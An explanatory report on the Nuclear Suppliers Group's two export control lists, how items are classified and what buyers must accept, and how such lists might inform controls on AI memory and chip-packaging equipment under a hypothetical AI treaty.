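# The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two control lists as a model for AI memory and chip-packaging equipment

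## What are the two nuclear lists, and what are the AI packaging items?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of 48 governments that apply common guidelines to their exports of nuclear and nuclear-related goods. The guidelines are not binding under international law, and each government implements them through its own export licensing. They include two control lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use. The Dual-Use List covers industrial goods, such as certain machine tools, that both ordinary factories and weapons programmes might want.

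An international agreement that limited or monitored the computing hardware behind advanced AI would need its own control lists. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several. Such an agreement might cover the goods used in chip packaging, the stage of production at which manufacturers join a processor to its memory. These include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the machines that stack it (called bonders), and the tools for making interposers, the finely wired layers that connect memory and processor.

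### How the nuclear lists came about

A country that imports a reactor, or a plant to make fuel for one, also gains some of the means to make a bomb. Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, therefore bars parties from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, a system of international inspection. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

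The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so an exporter that read the phrase narrowly could take sales from one that read it broadly. Fifteen supplier states therefore began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase covered and on what terms they would sell. According to the Zangger Committee's (2026) paper for this year's NPT review conference, they agreed in 1972 on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and one for equipment. The memoranda became public in September 1974 and became known as the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards in the country that receives it. The committee still meets, now with 39 members, and last amended its list in November 2025.

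India, which had refused to sign the NPT, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* (Hafeez, 2024) describes how much of the groundwork came from civil cooperation. Canada had agreed in 1956 to help India build a reactor, the United States had agreed to supply heavy water for it, and India had bought the design of a plutonium extraction plant from a US firm. Indian diplomats held that the explosion was peaceful and so broke no agreement with Canada or the United States. The head of the test team conceded in 1997 that it had been a weapons test.

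The main suppliers responded with a series of meetings in London. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan attended in 1975, and more governments joined over the next three years. The participants included states outside the NPT, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history (2026). They drew on the Zangger Committee's work and in 1978 published guidelines with their own Trigger List. The two trigger lists still differ slightly in scope and in the conditions they attach to a sale.

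The NSG then did very little until 1991. It revived partly because of recommendations from the 1990 NPT review conference and partly because of the discovery that Iraq, an NPT party, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed ones. In Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted a second set of guidelines for goods that have ordinary uses but could also contribute significantly to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. These guidelines include the Dual-Use List. The 1978 guidelines became Part 1 of the NSG's rules and the new ones Part 2. The Zangger Committee has no counterpart to Part 2, because it interprets Article III.2, and a dual-use machine is by definition not designed especially for nuclear work. Most entries on the Dual-Use List describe goods by measurable properties rather than by the purpose they were designed for.

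The NSG is influential but loosely organized. It decides by consensus, holds one plenary meeting a year and has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records. Each government applies its own law to the export licence applications it receives, and the group takes no collective decision on individual sales.

### Safeguards and the gas centrifuge

Safeguards are technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state is not misusing nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. A state accepts them by concluding a safeguards agreement with the agency. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle. The agency collects the available information about a state's nuclear programme and compares it with the state's declarations. It then decides which measures suit that state, carries out the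 checks in the field and at headquarters, and follows up inconsistencies before drawing a conclusion for the year.

Much of the nuclear trade that worries governments concerns enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that splits easily, while reactor fuel needs between 3 and 5 percent, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 moves to the wall and the lighter uranium-235 collects near the centre. Operators connect many centrifuges in series, each feeding slightly enriched gas to the next, until the uranium is enriched enough for reactor fuel or a weapon.

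### How an AI accelerator gets its memory

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Conventional memory sits on separate chips elsewhere on the circuit board and sends data through fairly narrow channels, so a fast processor often sits idle until the data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens these delays by stacking memory chips vertically right beside the processor, with many more channels between the two. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, and every major maker of AI chips now uses it.

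Production begins with wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a manufacturer builds DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Each wafer holds many dies, the separate pieces of circuitry that will be stacked. An etching tool cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and a plating tool uses electric current to fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), let the dies in a stack exchange signals through one another. HBM4, the newest generation, has more than 20,000 TSVs, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk by the largest HBM maker.

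*Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), an article for the toolmaker Applied Materials, describes two more machines used around the copper fill: a polisher that flattens the wafer and a deposition tool that lays down films to keep it from bending. Bending is a concern because manufacturers next thin HBM dies to roughly one twenty-fifth the thickness of ordinary DRAM, to fit more layers into a package of limited height, and silicon that thin warps easily. After thinning, they finish the back of the wafer and cut it into dies.

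Then comes stacking. At the bottom goes a base die, a logic chip that handles the traffic between the memory and the processor, and on top of it go up to 16 memory dies. The machine that aligns and joins them is the bonder. In today's HBM the dies meet at microbumps, tiny metal contacts, and manufacturers have more than one way of joining these:

- In thermocompression bonding, the machine joins the dies with heat and pressure, and a non-conductive film fills the space between them. ServeTheHome lists high productivity among its advantages and sensitivity to warped chips among its drawbacks.
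- In mass reflow with molded underfill, the method that SK hynix pioneered, the manufacturer melts the bumps between stacked chips and fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy compound. It copes better with thin, warped dies but sheds heat less well.
- Hybrid bonding does away with bumps. The machine places the dies at room temperature, and later heating fuses copper directly to copper and oxide to oxide. The stack comes out flatter and cooler, which is why SK hynix presents the method as its path to 20 or more layers.

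These categories are less clear-cut in practice. SK hynix, the company most closely associated with mass reflow, also buys thermocompression bonders.

The manufacturer tests each finished HBM stack, since a bad one would spoil an expensive package. A different factory makes the processor. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, typically a slab of silicon whose wiring is far finer than a circuit board's. Making the interposer requires etching, plating and polishing tools of the same broad kinds used to make the memory. Each stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 connections, or 2,048 in HBM4. Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging. The best-known version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC; Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. After more testing, the package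 is an accelerator ready for assembly into a server.

### The suppliers in 2026

Just three manufacturers accounted for 97 percent of HBM wafer production at the start of the year, according to AI Frontiers: the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung, and their US rival Micron. In the second quarter SK hynix had half the HBM market and Samsung had a third, up from 15 percent a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by Mishra (2026). The Chinese manufacturer to watch is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In February it was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what the Korean firms first produced in 2016, and was reportedly working on the third generation. Its share of the overall DRAM market rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM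 Market Share*.

Thermocompression bonders come mostly from one South Korean firm, Hanmi Semiconductor. It took 71.2 percent of revenue from bonders for HBM in the first three quarters of 2025, followed by SEMES with 13.1 percent and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics with 5.6 percent each. Hanmi announced these figures, which come from the research firm TechInsights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). SK hynix also uses Hanwha Semitech, another Korean maker, and reportedly ordered HBM4 bonders from Singapore-based ASMPT while Hanmi and Hanwha were fighting over patents, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). Hanmi has warned that demand for its machines could exceed supply from 2027, according to Hsiao's *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants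 US flag* (2026).

In hybrid bonders, by contrast, TrendForce puts the Dutch company BESI and ASMPT in front. Hanwha is preparing a second-generation machine, LG Electronics is reportedly aiming for mass production by 2028, and Hanmi is also developing a hybrid bonder. Applied Materials sells an integrated system called Kinex, and it also supplies the plating, polishing and deposition tools used earlier in the sequence. CXMT's production depends on equipment from Applied, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, among others.

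TSMC dominates the last step, packaging on an interposer. It also has a growing part in the memory, since SK hynix has outsourced the base die to it from HBM4 onward, as Digital Today reported. Hanmi has moved from memory into packaging. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) lists five 2.5D packaging systems among the machines Hanmi showed in October.

### Why a treaty might watch packaging

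A government that signed an AI treaty would want to know that no other party had a secret stock of accelerators, but such a stock is hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such agreements might be enforced, cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better. Still, satellites may miss data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, because smaller sites look more like other buildings.

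If every new accelerator is monitored from the time it leaves the factory, inspectors have to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. The remaining difficulty is production that the monitors do not see. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, noted that the owner of a declared chip factory, or fab, could under-report its output, install undeclared machines there, or build another fab in secret. His remedies for the first two included meters on the machines and site inspections. For a secret fab, he proposed monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs to find purchases that no declared fab accounts for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each transfer of components along the supply chain.

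Packaging matters to the argument because few companies do it and all leading accelerators need it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring production is feasible because TSMC dominates interposer packaging, only three companies make HBM, and production of advanced logic chips and the lithography machines that print them is similarly concentrated. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also treats logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging as the key inputs for which AI chips compete in its writing on export licences. HBM also helps identify AI chips. A plant that prints AI processors may print smartphone chips on the same lines, but current AI chips are recognisable by their large HBM capacity, according to the treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website. Manufacturers make memory and processors separately, so anyone who diverted a batch of processors would still need HBM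 and a plant able to join the two.

Baker wrote about following suppliers' sales for fabs, but the idea also applies to this stage, because a hidden HBM line would need bonders and only a handful of firms sell them. It is less clear how soon anyone could build such a line. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because of their size and complexity, and expect that to hold for the coming years. They think tracking chipmaking equipment would matter more later, if useful AI chips became easier to make.

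*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a published draft, already includes HBM fabrication and packaging among the activities that an international body would monitor. It leaves the definitions of AI chips, production facilities and "relevant hardware" to an annex.

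## How does the Nuclear Suppliers Group decide which list an item belongs on?

The Trigger List classifies items by purpose and the Dual-Use List mostly by measurable properties, so one product can seem to fit both. An exporter therefore has to rule out the Trigger List first. The titles of the dual-use chapters on enrichment and heavy water equipment exclude Trigger List items, and several dual-use entries refer to the Trigger List for versions of the same product built for nuclear plants.

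An item's list matters because only the Trigger List makes safeguards a condition of sale. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the list also determines which US agency handles the export application. The commission regulates exports of nuclear equipment and material, and the Department of Commerce regulates exports of dual-use goods.

### Items made for nuclear work

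The guiding question for the Trigger List is whether an item meets the "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) criteria for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. The NSG says this in its account of its origins and role, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Neither the NPT nor the NSG defines EDP. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which contain the Trigger List, define twelve other terms, including "development", "production" and "software".

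The guidelines rely on examples. One annex names nuclear material and seven broad categories of equipment and supplies, such as reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants. A second annex lists the components in each category, with notes on what each one does and how to recognise it.

The NSG calls this list illustrative. For reactors, the guidelines set a boundary that includes anything that is inside or directly attached to the vessel, controls the power level in the core, or normally holds or touches the primary coolant. They list ten kinds of component within that boundary, but each government reserves the right to apply the same rules to others, so a part missing from the annex can still fall under the guidelines.

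The EDP label marks an item as specific to the nuclear process and does not imply a weapon. Reactor vessels, control rods, coolant pumps and the metal tubes that hold fuel are all EDP items, and most of them go to civil power stations. A utility can legitimately buy an EDP item, such as a new steam generator.

An item can carry the label even if it is easy to make. According to the notes on gas centrifuges, some of the stationary parts are easy to fabricate and need no unusual materials. They are on the list because they are parts of a centrifuge. The notes also say that a plant needs so many of them that the quantity ordered can be an important sign of the buyer's intent.

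An EDP item and an ordinary one can be very similar. The list includes heat exchangers for a reactor's primary coolant but not those for its emergency cooling system. It includes a neutron measurement system if its maker built it to work with the automated process controls of a reprocessing plant, but not if the maker built it to account for nuclear material, which is what safeguards inspectors need.

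Some entries depart from a pure test of design by setting specifications for a material but covering it only if it is for a particular use. Heavy water, in which a heavier isotope called deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, and very pure graphite are both used in certain reactors but also have other uses. Graphite is covered if it has less than 5 parts per million of boron equivalent (a measure of impurities that absorb neutrons), a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre and a weight above 1 kilogram, but only when the exporting government determines that it is for a reactor.

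A buyer's stated purpose can take graphite off the Trigger List, but not a gas centrifuge. The controls on centrifuges apply even if the buyer wants to separate isotopes of another element for medicine or research, because the equipment is so closely related to what a uranium plant uses. For laser and chemical separation methods, the relationship depends on the element, and suppliers judge case by case.

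### "Significant" and "controllable"

The NSG cannot define dual-use goods by a nuclear purpose, so it has to describe them precisely enough that the description alone determines whether an item is controlled. It calls the Dual-Use List definitive and says the entries are narrowly worded to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

The IAEA circular explains neither word. The first presumably refers to how much an item could contribute to a weapon or to nuclear work outside safeguards. The second is less clear, but judging by the entries, a product is controllable if an exporter and a licensing officer can each tell from a specification sheet or a test whether it fits the description. The number of suppliers presumably matters too, since a control achieves little if the buyer can get the item elsewhere. The circular sets out no procedure for weighing these factors.

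A typical entry lists several properties, and an item must have all of them to be covered. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover a vacuum pump only if its inlet is at least 380 millimetres across, it moves at least 15 cubic metres per second, and it can reach a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals. An entry without specifications, such as the one for the chemical chlorine trifluoride, covers every variety of the item. The same rules apply to new and second-hand goods.

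Many of these numbers come from nuclear equipment. The Dual-Use List covers maraging steel, a very strong alloy, with a tensile strength of at least 1,950 megapascals, and certain aluminium alloys with a strength of at least 460. The Trigger List gives the same two strengths in its note on materials for centrifuge rotors. The NSG has explicitly linked its dual-use limits for composite tubes to centrifuges. During a review that ended in 2013, it raised the maximum centrifuge diameter on the Trigger List from 400 to 650 millimetres. In July 2023 it gave the dual-use entry for tubes the same upper limit so that the entry would cover tubes usable as rotors, according to the NSG's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023). It also added a maximum wall thickness of 12 millimetres to exclude thick tubes.

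The parameters are a substitute for purpose. A tube of that width, wall thickness and fibre could be a centrifuge rotor, whatever its maker intended. Any such substitute will cover some goods made for harmless uses, and the NSG exempts the more predictable ones. Many of these exemptions depend on purpose. For example, the entry for induction furnaces excludes those designed for processing semiconductor wafers, and the entry for superconducting magnets excludes those exported as part of medical scanners.

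A few dual-use entries define an item almost entirely by its purpose. One covers equipment for assembling gas centrifuge rotors and gives no numerical threshold. This equipment is probably on the dual-use list rather than the Trigger List because it is used to make centrifuges and never handles uranium itself. The NSG does not apply that reasoning everywhere, though, since the Trigger List includes systems designed to manufacture cladding for nuclear fuel.

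### Frequency changers, which appear on both lists

Frequency changers are power supplies that convert current from one frequency to another. Factories use them to set the speed of electric motors, and manufacturers sell them under names such as inverter, variable speed drive and AC power supply. Centrifuge plants need them because centrifuge motors run at a high and very steady frequency.

The dual-use entry, numbered 3.A.1, covers a frequency changer that can drive a motor and meets three conditions together:

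- it has a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, a measure of electrical power;
- it operates at 600 hertz or more;
- it controls the frequency to better than 0.2 percent.

An old-fashioned light bulb draws about 40 volt-amperes, so the power condition excludes very little industrial equipment. Most exclusions come from the frequency and stability conditions. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz, and many ordinary motors need frequencies far below 600 hertz.

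The Trigger List entry for frequency changers, 5.2.5, also requires 600 hertz or more and frequency control better than 0.2 percent. It gives no power figure, but it applies to frequency changers made to supply centrifuge motor stators, the fixed windings that turn the rotor, and the entry for those stators specifies at least 600 hertz and 40 volt-amperes. Because all three dual-use thresholds also appear on the Trigger List, a licensing officer cannot separate the two kinds of frequency changer by performance and has to ask whether the maker designed or prepared the unit for a centrifuge motor.

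A drive for a high-speed milling spindle that runs at 1,000 hertz and holds its frequency to 0.1 percent falls under the dual-use entry. If the manufacturer reworks it to match a centrifuge stator, it becomes a Trigger List item, which is presumably why that list's wording is "designed or prepared". A drive with a maximum frequency of 400 hertz is on neither list.

A drive built for centrifuges that holds its frequency only to 0.3 percent does not meet the wording of either entry. Since the Trigger List is illustrative, a government could still argue that the drive is EDP. It could not similarly argue that an ordinary drive with the same performance belongs on the Dual-Use List, though it can still control additional goods under its own law.

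Several other products appear on both lists in a similar way. Uranium hexafluoride, which the table mentions, is the gas that enrichment plants process.

| Product | On the Trigger List if | On the Dual-Use List if |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency changer | made to supply centrifuge motor stators; 600 Hz or more; control better than 0.2% | 40 VA or more; 600 Hz or more; control better than 0.2% |
| Thin-walled tube | made as a centrifuge rotor tube; 75 to 650 mm across; wall of 12 mm or less; high-strength material | composite structure; 75 to 650 mm inside diameter; wall of 12 mm or less; made with listed fibres |
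| Mass spectrometer | made to sample uranium hexafluoride streams on-line; measures ions of 320 mass units or more to better than 1 part in 320; further conditions on the ion source and collector | one of five listed types; measures ions of 230 mass units or more to better than 2 parts in 230 |
| Bellows-sealed valve | made for centrifuge enrichment plants; 10 to 160 mm inside diameter; resists uranium hexafluoride | 5 mm or larger; wholly made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys |

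In every pair, the Trigger List specifies both an item's purpose and its physical features. The physical features help officials check a seller's claim about a product's use. For example, it would be hard for a seller to claim convincingly that a valve lined to withstand uranium hexafluoride is meant for ordinary plumbing.

### Machine tools and the 6-micrometre limit

A threshold sorts goods reliably only if everyone measures them in the same way, which can require detailed rules. Entry 1.B.2, for example, covers machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites and that, according to the manufacturer's specification, can be fitted with electronics to control two or more axes at once. Because the test is whether the electronics can be fitted, shipping a machine without its controller does not exempt it.

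The main parameter is positioning accuracy, which is roughly how far a moving part can end up from its intended position. A lathe falls under the entry if its accuracy is better (smaller) than 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) along any linear axis and it can machine workpieces more than 35 millimetres in diameter. The accuracy limit is also 6 micrometres for milling machines, and it is 4 micrometres for grinding machines.

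A milling or grinding machine also qualifies, regardless of its accuracy, if it has two or more rotary axes for contouring or can coordinate five or more axes simultaneously. Exemptions include very long milling machines with poor accuracy on their main axis and machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or the screws used in extruders. If a machine can both turn and mill, the exporter must check it against the limits for each.

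The required test is ISO 230/2 in its 1988 edition, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Naming the edition avoids disputes, since a different procedure could give the same machine a different figure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adds conditions of its own in the definitions section of the dual-use guidelines:

- For 12 hours before the test and throughout it, the machine and the measuring equipment stay at the same ambient temperature. During the 12 hours the slides keep moving exactly as they will in the test, which lets the machine warm up.
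- The builder fits whatever mechanical, electronic or software corrections it will export with the machine.
- The measuring equipment is at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be.
- The supply voltage stays within 10 percent of its nominal value, and the power does not cut out.
- The tester moves one axis at its rapid traverse rate, stopping at a series of positions from one end to the other without returning to the start. The other axes stay at mid-travel.

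The second condition matters most for enforcement. Without it, a builder could test a lathe without software correction, get a result of 9 micrometres, well outside the controlled range, and then ship the lathe with software that reduces the figure to 5.

Testing every machine this way would be slow, so national authorities may accept a single stated figure for a whole model. The builder selects five machines of the model, measures the accuracy of each linear axis on each machine, and averages the results axis by axis. For the x-axis:

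Stated accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅) ÷ 5

where each A is the value measured on one of the five machines. Suppose five lathes come out at 5.8, 6.1, 6.3, 6.4 and 6.4 micrometres. The average is 6.2, so the x-axis does not put the model on the list, and if the other axes do no better, the builder can export all of its lathes of that model as uncontrolled machines. That includes the one that measured 5.8. The NSG evidently accepts some leakage of this kind in return for a procedure that companies can follow.

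Under the guidelines, builders should have to reaffirm the stated accuracy of models just outside the control limit every eighteen months. This covers uncontrolled lathes and milling machines with a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better on any axis, and uncontrolled grinding machines with 6 micrometres or better. It would apply to the lathe in the example. The guidelines give no reason, but gradual improvements in manufacturing could easily make such a model accurate enough to be controlled without a redesign.

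These criteria cover only what a machine can do. A 5-micrometre lathe is on the list whether a car-parts factory or a weapons workshop orders it. A government considers the buyer later, when it decides whether to grant the licence.

### Component parts, principal elements and software keys

A buyer who cannot get a listed machine might try to get its parts. Both lists carry a general note that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the controls. Under the same note, governments will "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts", which implies that they do not have one.

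Some entries cover a product's parts as well as the product itself. The Trigger List entry for frequency changers includes their parts and sub-assemblies, and the dual-use entry for high-speed cameras names specific tubes, plug-in units and electronics. For parts that no entry covers, each government takes "such action as it can", so one member may block parts that another would let through.

An unlisted machine can also contain a listed part. Under General Note 3 of the Dual-Use List, the controls cover the whole machine if the listed part is its "principal element" and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. To judge whether a part is the principal element, governments weigh its quantity, its value, the technological know-how involved and any special circumstances.

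Manufacturers build frequency changers into many products. Entry 3.A.1 covers one inside a machine tool, a vehicle or a consumer product only if it would meet the three thresholds once removed, and even then General Note 3 applies. A large packaging line containing one such frequency changer would probably not be controlled, since the part accounts for little of the line's value. Fifty cheap "test benches" that each contain little besides a 1,000-hertz frequency changer probably would be controlled. No set percentage of value makes a part the principal element, so officials must judge the cases in between.

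Software raises a different problem, because a manufacturer can sell the same hardware at several performance levels and use code to limit the cheaper versions. Suppose a frequency changer could run at 1,000 hertz but its software limits it to 500. Under the notes to 3.A.1, the government decides whether it meets the thresholds "taking into account hardware and software constraints". The government may well conclude that the locked frequency changer is not on the list.

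However, the code that removes the lock is on the list. Entry 3.D.2 covers software and encryption keys specially designed to raise or release the performance of an unlisted frequency changer to meet the thresholds. Entry 3.D.3 covers software that does the same for a frequency changer already on the list. The NSG applies matching rules to high-speed cameras, which weapons designers use to study explosions.

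This arrangement spares manufacturers from building separate hardware for the ordinary market, but it depends heavily on the lock. A buyer with good engineers may be able to defeat the lock without applying for the key, and an official who doubts the lock is secure has reason to treat the drive as listed from the start.

A licence for a listed item also covers the minimum software the same buyer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it, but not the source code. Bug fixes for a legally exported item are also covered if they do not improve its capability or performance. The NSG added these allowances in 2019, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019).

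### Entries that have moved or disappeared

The NSG's Consultative Group, which meets between plenaries, can ask a group of technical experts whether to remove an entry from the lists, whether a parameter is out of date, or whether a new technology needs an entry. The most thorough review so far ended in 2013 and produced 54 amendments.

Sometimes an item changes lists. Dual-use entry 4.B.1 used to cover columns that exchange hydrogen isotopes between water and hydrogen sulphide, which is one way to make heavy water. It applied to columns of fine-grained carbon steel that were at least 1.8 metres in diameter and could operate at 2 megapascals or more. Columns made especially for heavy water production were already on the Trigger List. The NSG then widened the Trigger List entry, which made 4.B.1 redundant, and the 2019 revision published by the IAEA recorded the deletion of 4.B.1. The number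 remains on the Dual-Use List with a note that it has been out of use since 23 June 2017.

The change affected companies selling such columns, because their sales now came under the rules for nuclear equipment even though the columns were the same.

The Zangger Committee, which keeps the older trigger list, removed an item for the opposite reason in November 2025. The IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025) reports that the committee deleted infrared absorption analysers, which are used in heavy water plants, on the ground that the analysers in those plants are not especially designed or prepared for heavy water production. An ordinary instrument can fail the EDP test even if every plant of a certain kind needs it. The committee has no dual-use list to move the analysers to, so they dropped out of its controls. The same revision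 added three newer processes for producing or upgrading heavy water.

Most amendments are smaller and concern wording, which matters more in a definitive list than in an illustrative one. In 2019 the NSG found that its entry on tritium equipment could be read as covering every purification system based on metal hydrides, so it added words to limit this to systems for hydrogen isotopes, as it had intended. It also replaced an outdated unit of atomic mass in the entry for mass spectrometers, to close what it called a possible legal loophole. In 2023 it narrowed an entry for platinum catalysts to the wet-proofed kind used in heavy water and tritium plants.

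The NSG has revised the lists since July 2023. In 2025 it amended the dual-use entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. It lowered the range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate and added helium to the entry, which had covered only hydrogen, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). The presentation lists no other change from that year's plenary, so the thresholds for frequency changers and machine tools stayed the same. On 21 April 2026, the IAEA published consolidated versions of both lists that include the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

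The Nuclear Suppliers Group says on its website that its yearly updates are preliminary and that the IAEA's publication, issued every three years, is the official version. Each government chooses which to act on, so for a while after any amendment, the same turboexpander can be on one member country's list but not another's.

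## What must a buyer accept before an item on each list is exported?

The NSG sets conditions of supply for Trigger List items, and an exporting government should refuse the sale if the buyer's country does not meet them. For Dual-Use List items, it mostly gives governments criteria for judging the risk of misuse. Louis Reitmann draws this distinction in his 2025 brief on the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Enrichment and reprocessing equipment has stricter conditions than the rest of the Trigger List. The table starts with the strictest class and applies to buyers in non-nuclear-weapon states, which under the NPT means every country except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

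| Class of item | Who makes the promises | Safeguards in the buyer's country | Resale to a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing equipment | the buyer's government, in an agreement with the supplier's | on all peaceful nuclear activities, with extra inspection powers | supplier's consent |
| Other Trigger List items | the buyer's government | on all peaceful nuclear activities | same assurances from the new recipient; supplier's consent in some cases |
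| Dual-Use List items | usually the end-user | one factor in the decision | supplier's consent if the buyer's country does not follow the NSG guidelines |
| Unlisted goods | nobody, unless the catch-all control applies | no condition | no common rule |

### Trigger List items need promises from a government

According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices*, every Trigger List item needs an assurance from one government to another, so that officials can check that the order and its stated use are genuine. A company that orders a reactor pump, for example, cannot give this assurance itself.

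The first assurance rules out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, even one intended for peaceful purposes, as India said its 1974 device was.

The buyer's government must also accept responsibility for physical protection, meaning guards, barriers and other measures against theft and unauthorised handling. It has to agree the level of protection with the supplier's government, in line with IAEA recommendations. The two governments also settle who is responsible for security during transport.

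The most demanding condition is full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines require the buyer's country to have an agreement in force that places all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. A country that wants to import one steam generator must therefore open its whole civil nuclear programme to inspection.

The Zangger Committee asks for much less. Its conditions, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), require safeguards on the supplied item and on nuclear material that the item, or the plant it goes into, produces, processes or uses. They apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, since those inside it have already accepted full-scope safeguards under the treaty. Under these conditions, a country outside the NPT could import a safeguarded reactor and also run a home-built one without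 inspections.

The NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply agreements at its 1992 meeting in Warsaw. Since then, only NPT parties and other states with full-scope agreements have been eligible for Trigger List items, apart from the exceptions described below and a special exemption for India in 2008. The NPT parties endorsed the full-scope rule at their 1995 conference.

The guidelines also cover what happens if safeguards end. If the buyer's country leaves its full-scope agreement, it must bring a new one into force that covers at least the supplied items and the material produced with them. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards there, the two governments should work out their own means of verification. If the buyer's government rejects those means, it should let the supplier take back the items and anything derived from them. A supplier is unlikely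 to remove a working reactor from an unwilling country, so this last promise probably matters more as a legal claim than as a practical remedy.

Two exceptions allow sales without full-scope safeguards. One covers exports that are essential to the safe operation of an existing plant, provided that the plant is under safeguards. The other covers agreements and contracts from 3 April 1992 or earlier or, for members that joined later, from before they adopted the guidelines. The guidelines do not apply at all to very small quantities of nuclear material, such as less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium sent to one country in a calendar year.

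### Resale, and how long the paperwork takes

A buyer could get around these conditions by passing the item on, so its government must promise that any later recipient will give the same assurances. The promise also covers Trigger List items that the buyer makes with the help of the original equipment or technology.

In three situations the new recipient's assurances are not enough, and the original supplier must also consent:

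- the country reselling the item does not itself require full-scope safeguards from its customers;
- the item is a facility, equipment or technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production;
- the item is heavy water or material usable in nuclear weapons.

According to the UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'*, a British exporter has to list its product's parts by country of origin and name the firms that made them, because officials may need consent from each of those countries. Officials also ask the buyer's government for assurances on explosive use, physical protection, safeguards and re-export, often in a formal diplomatic message called a note verbale. The buyer's government may question its own nuclear regulator or the buyer before it answers. Officials can sometimes reuse an earlier assurance.

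The reply has no deadline. The UK government advises most exporters to allow four months, although some replies arrive within weeks and a small fraction take over a year. Officials would not normally accept a sale to a stockist (a dealer who holds goods for resale), presumably because the stockist cannot identify the final user.

A buyer has no right to a Trigger List item even if its government meets every other condition, because the supplier makes the final judgement. Under the Non-Proliferation Principle, which the NSG adopted in 1994, a supplier should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or to nuclear terrorism. Reitmann links the principle to the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which showed that NPT membership and a safeguards agreement were not reliable evidence of a country's intentions.

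### Enrichment and reprocessing equipment

Enrichment plants can produce weapons-grade uranium, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country that owns either is much closer to a bomb than one that only operates reactors. The NSG has had special rules for both since 1978. The present criteria come from a later revision, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) reported when the IAEA published it.

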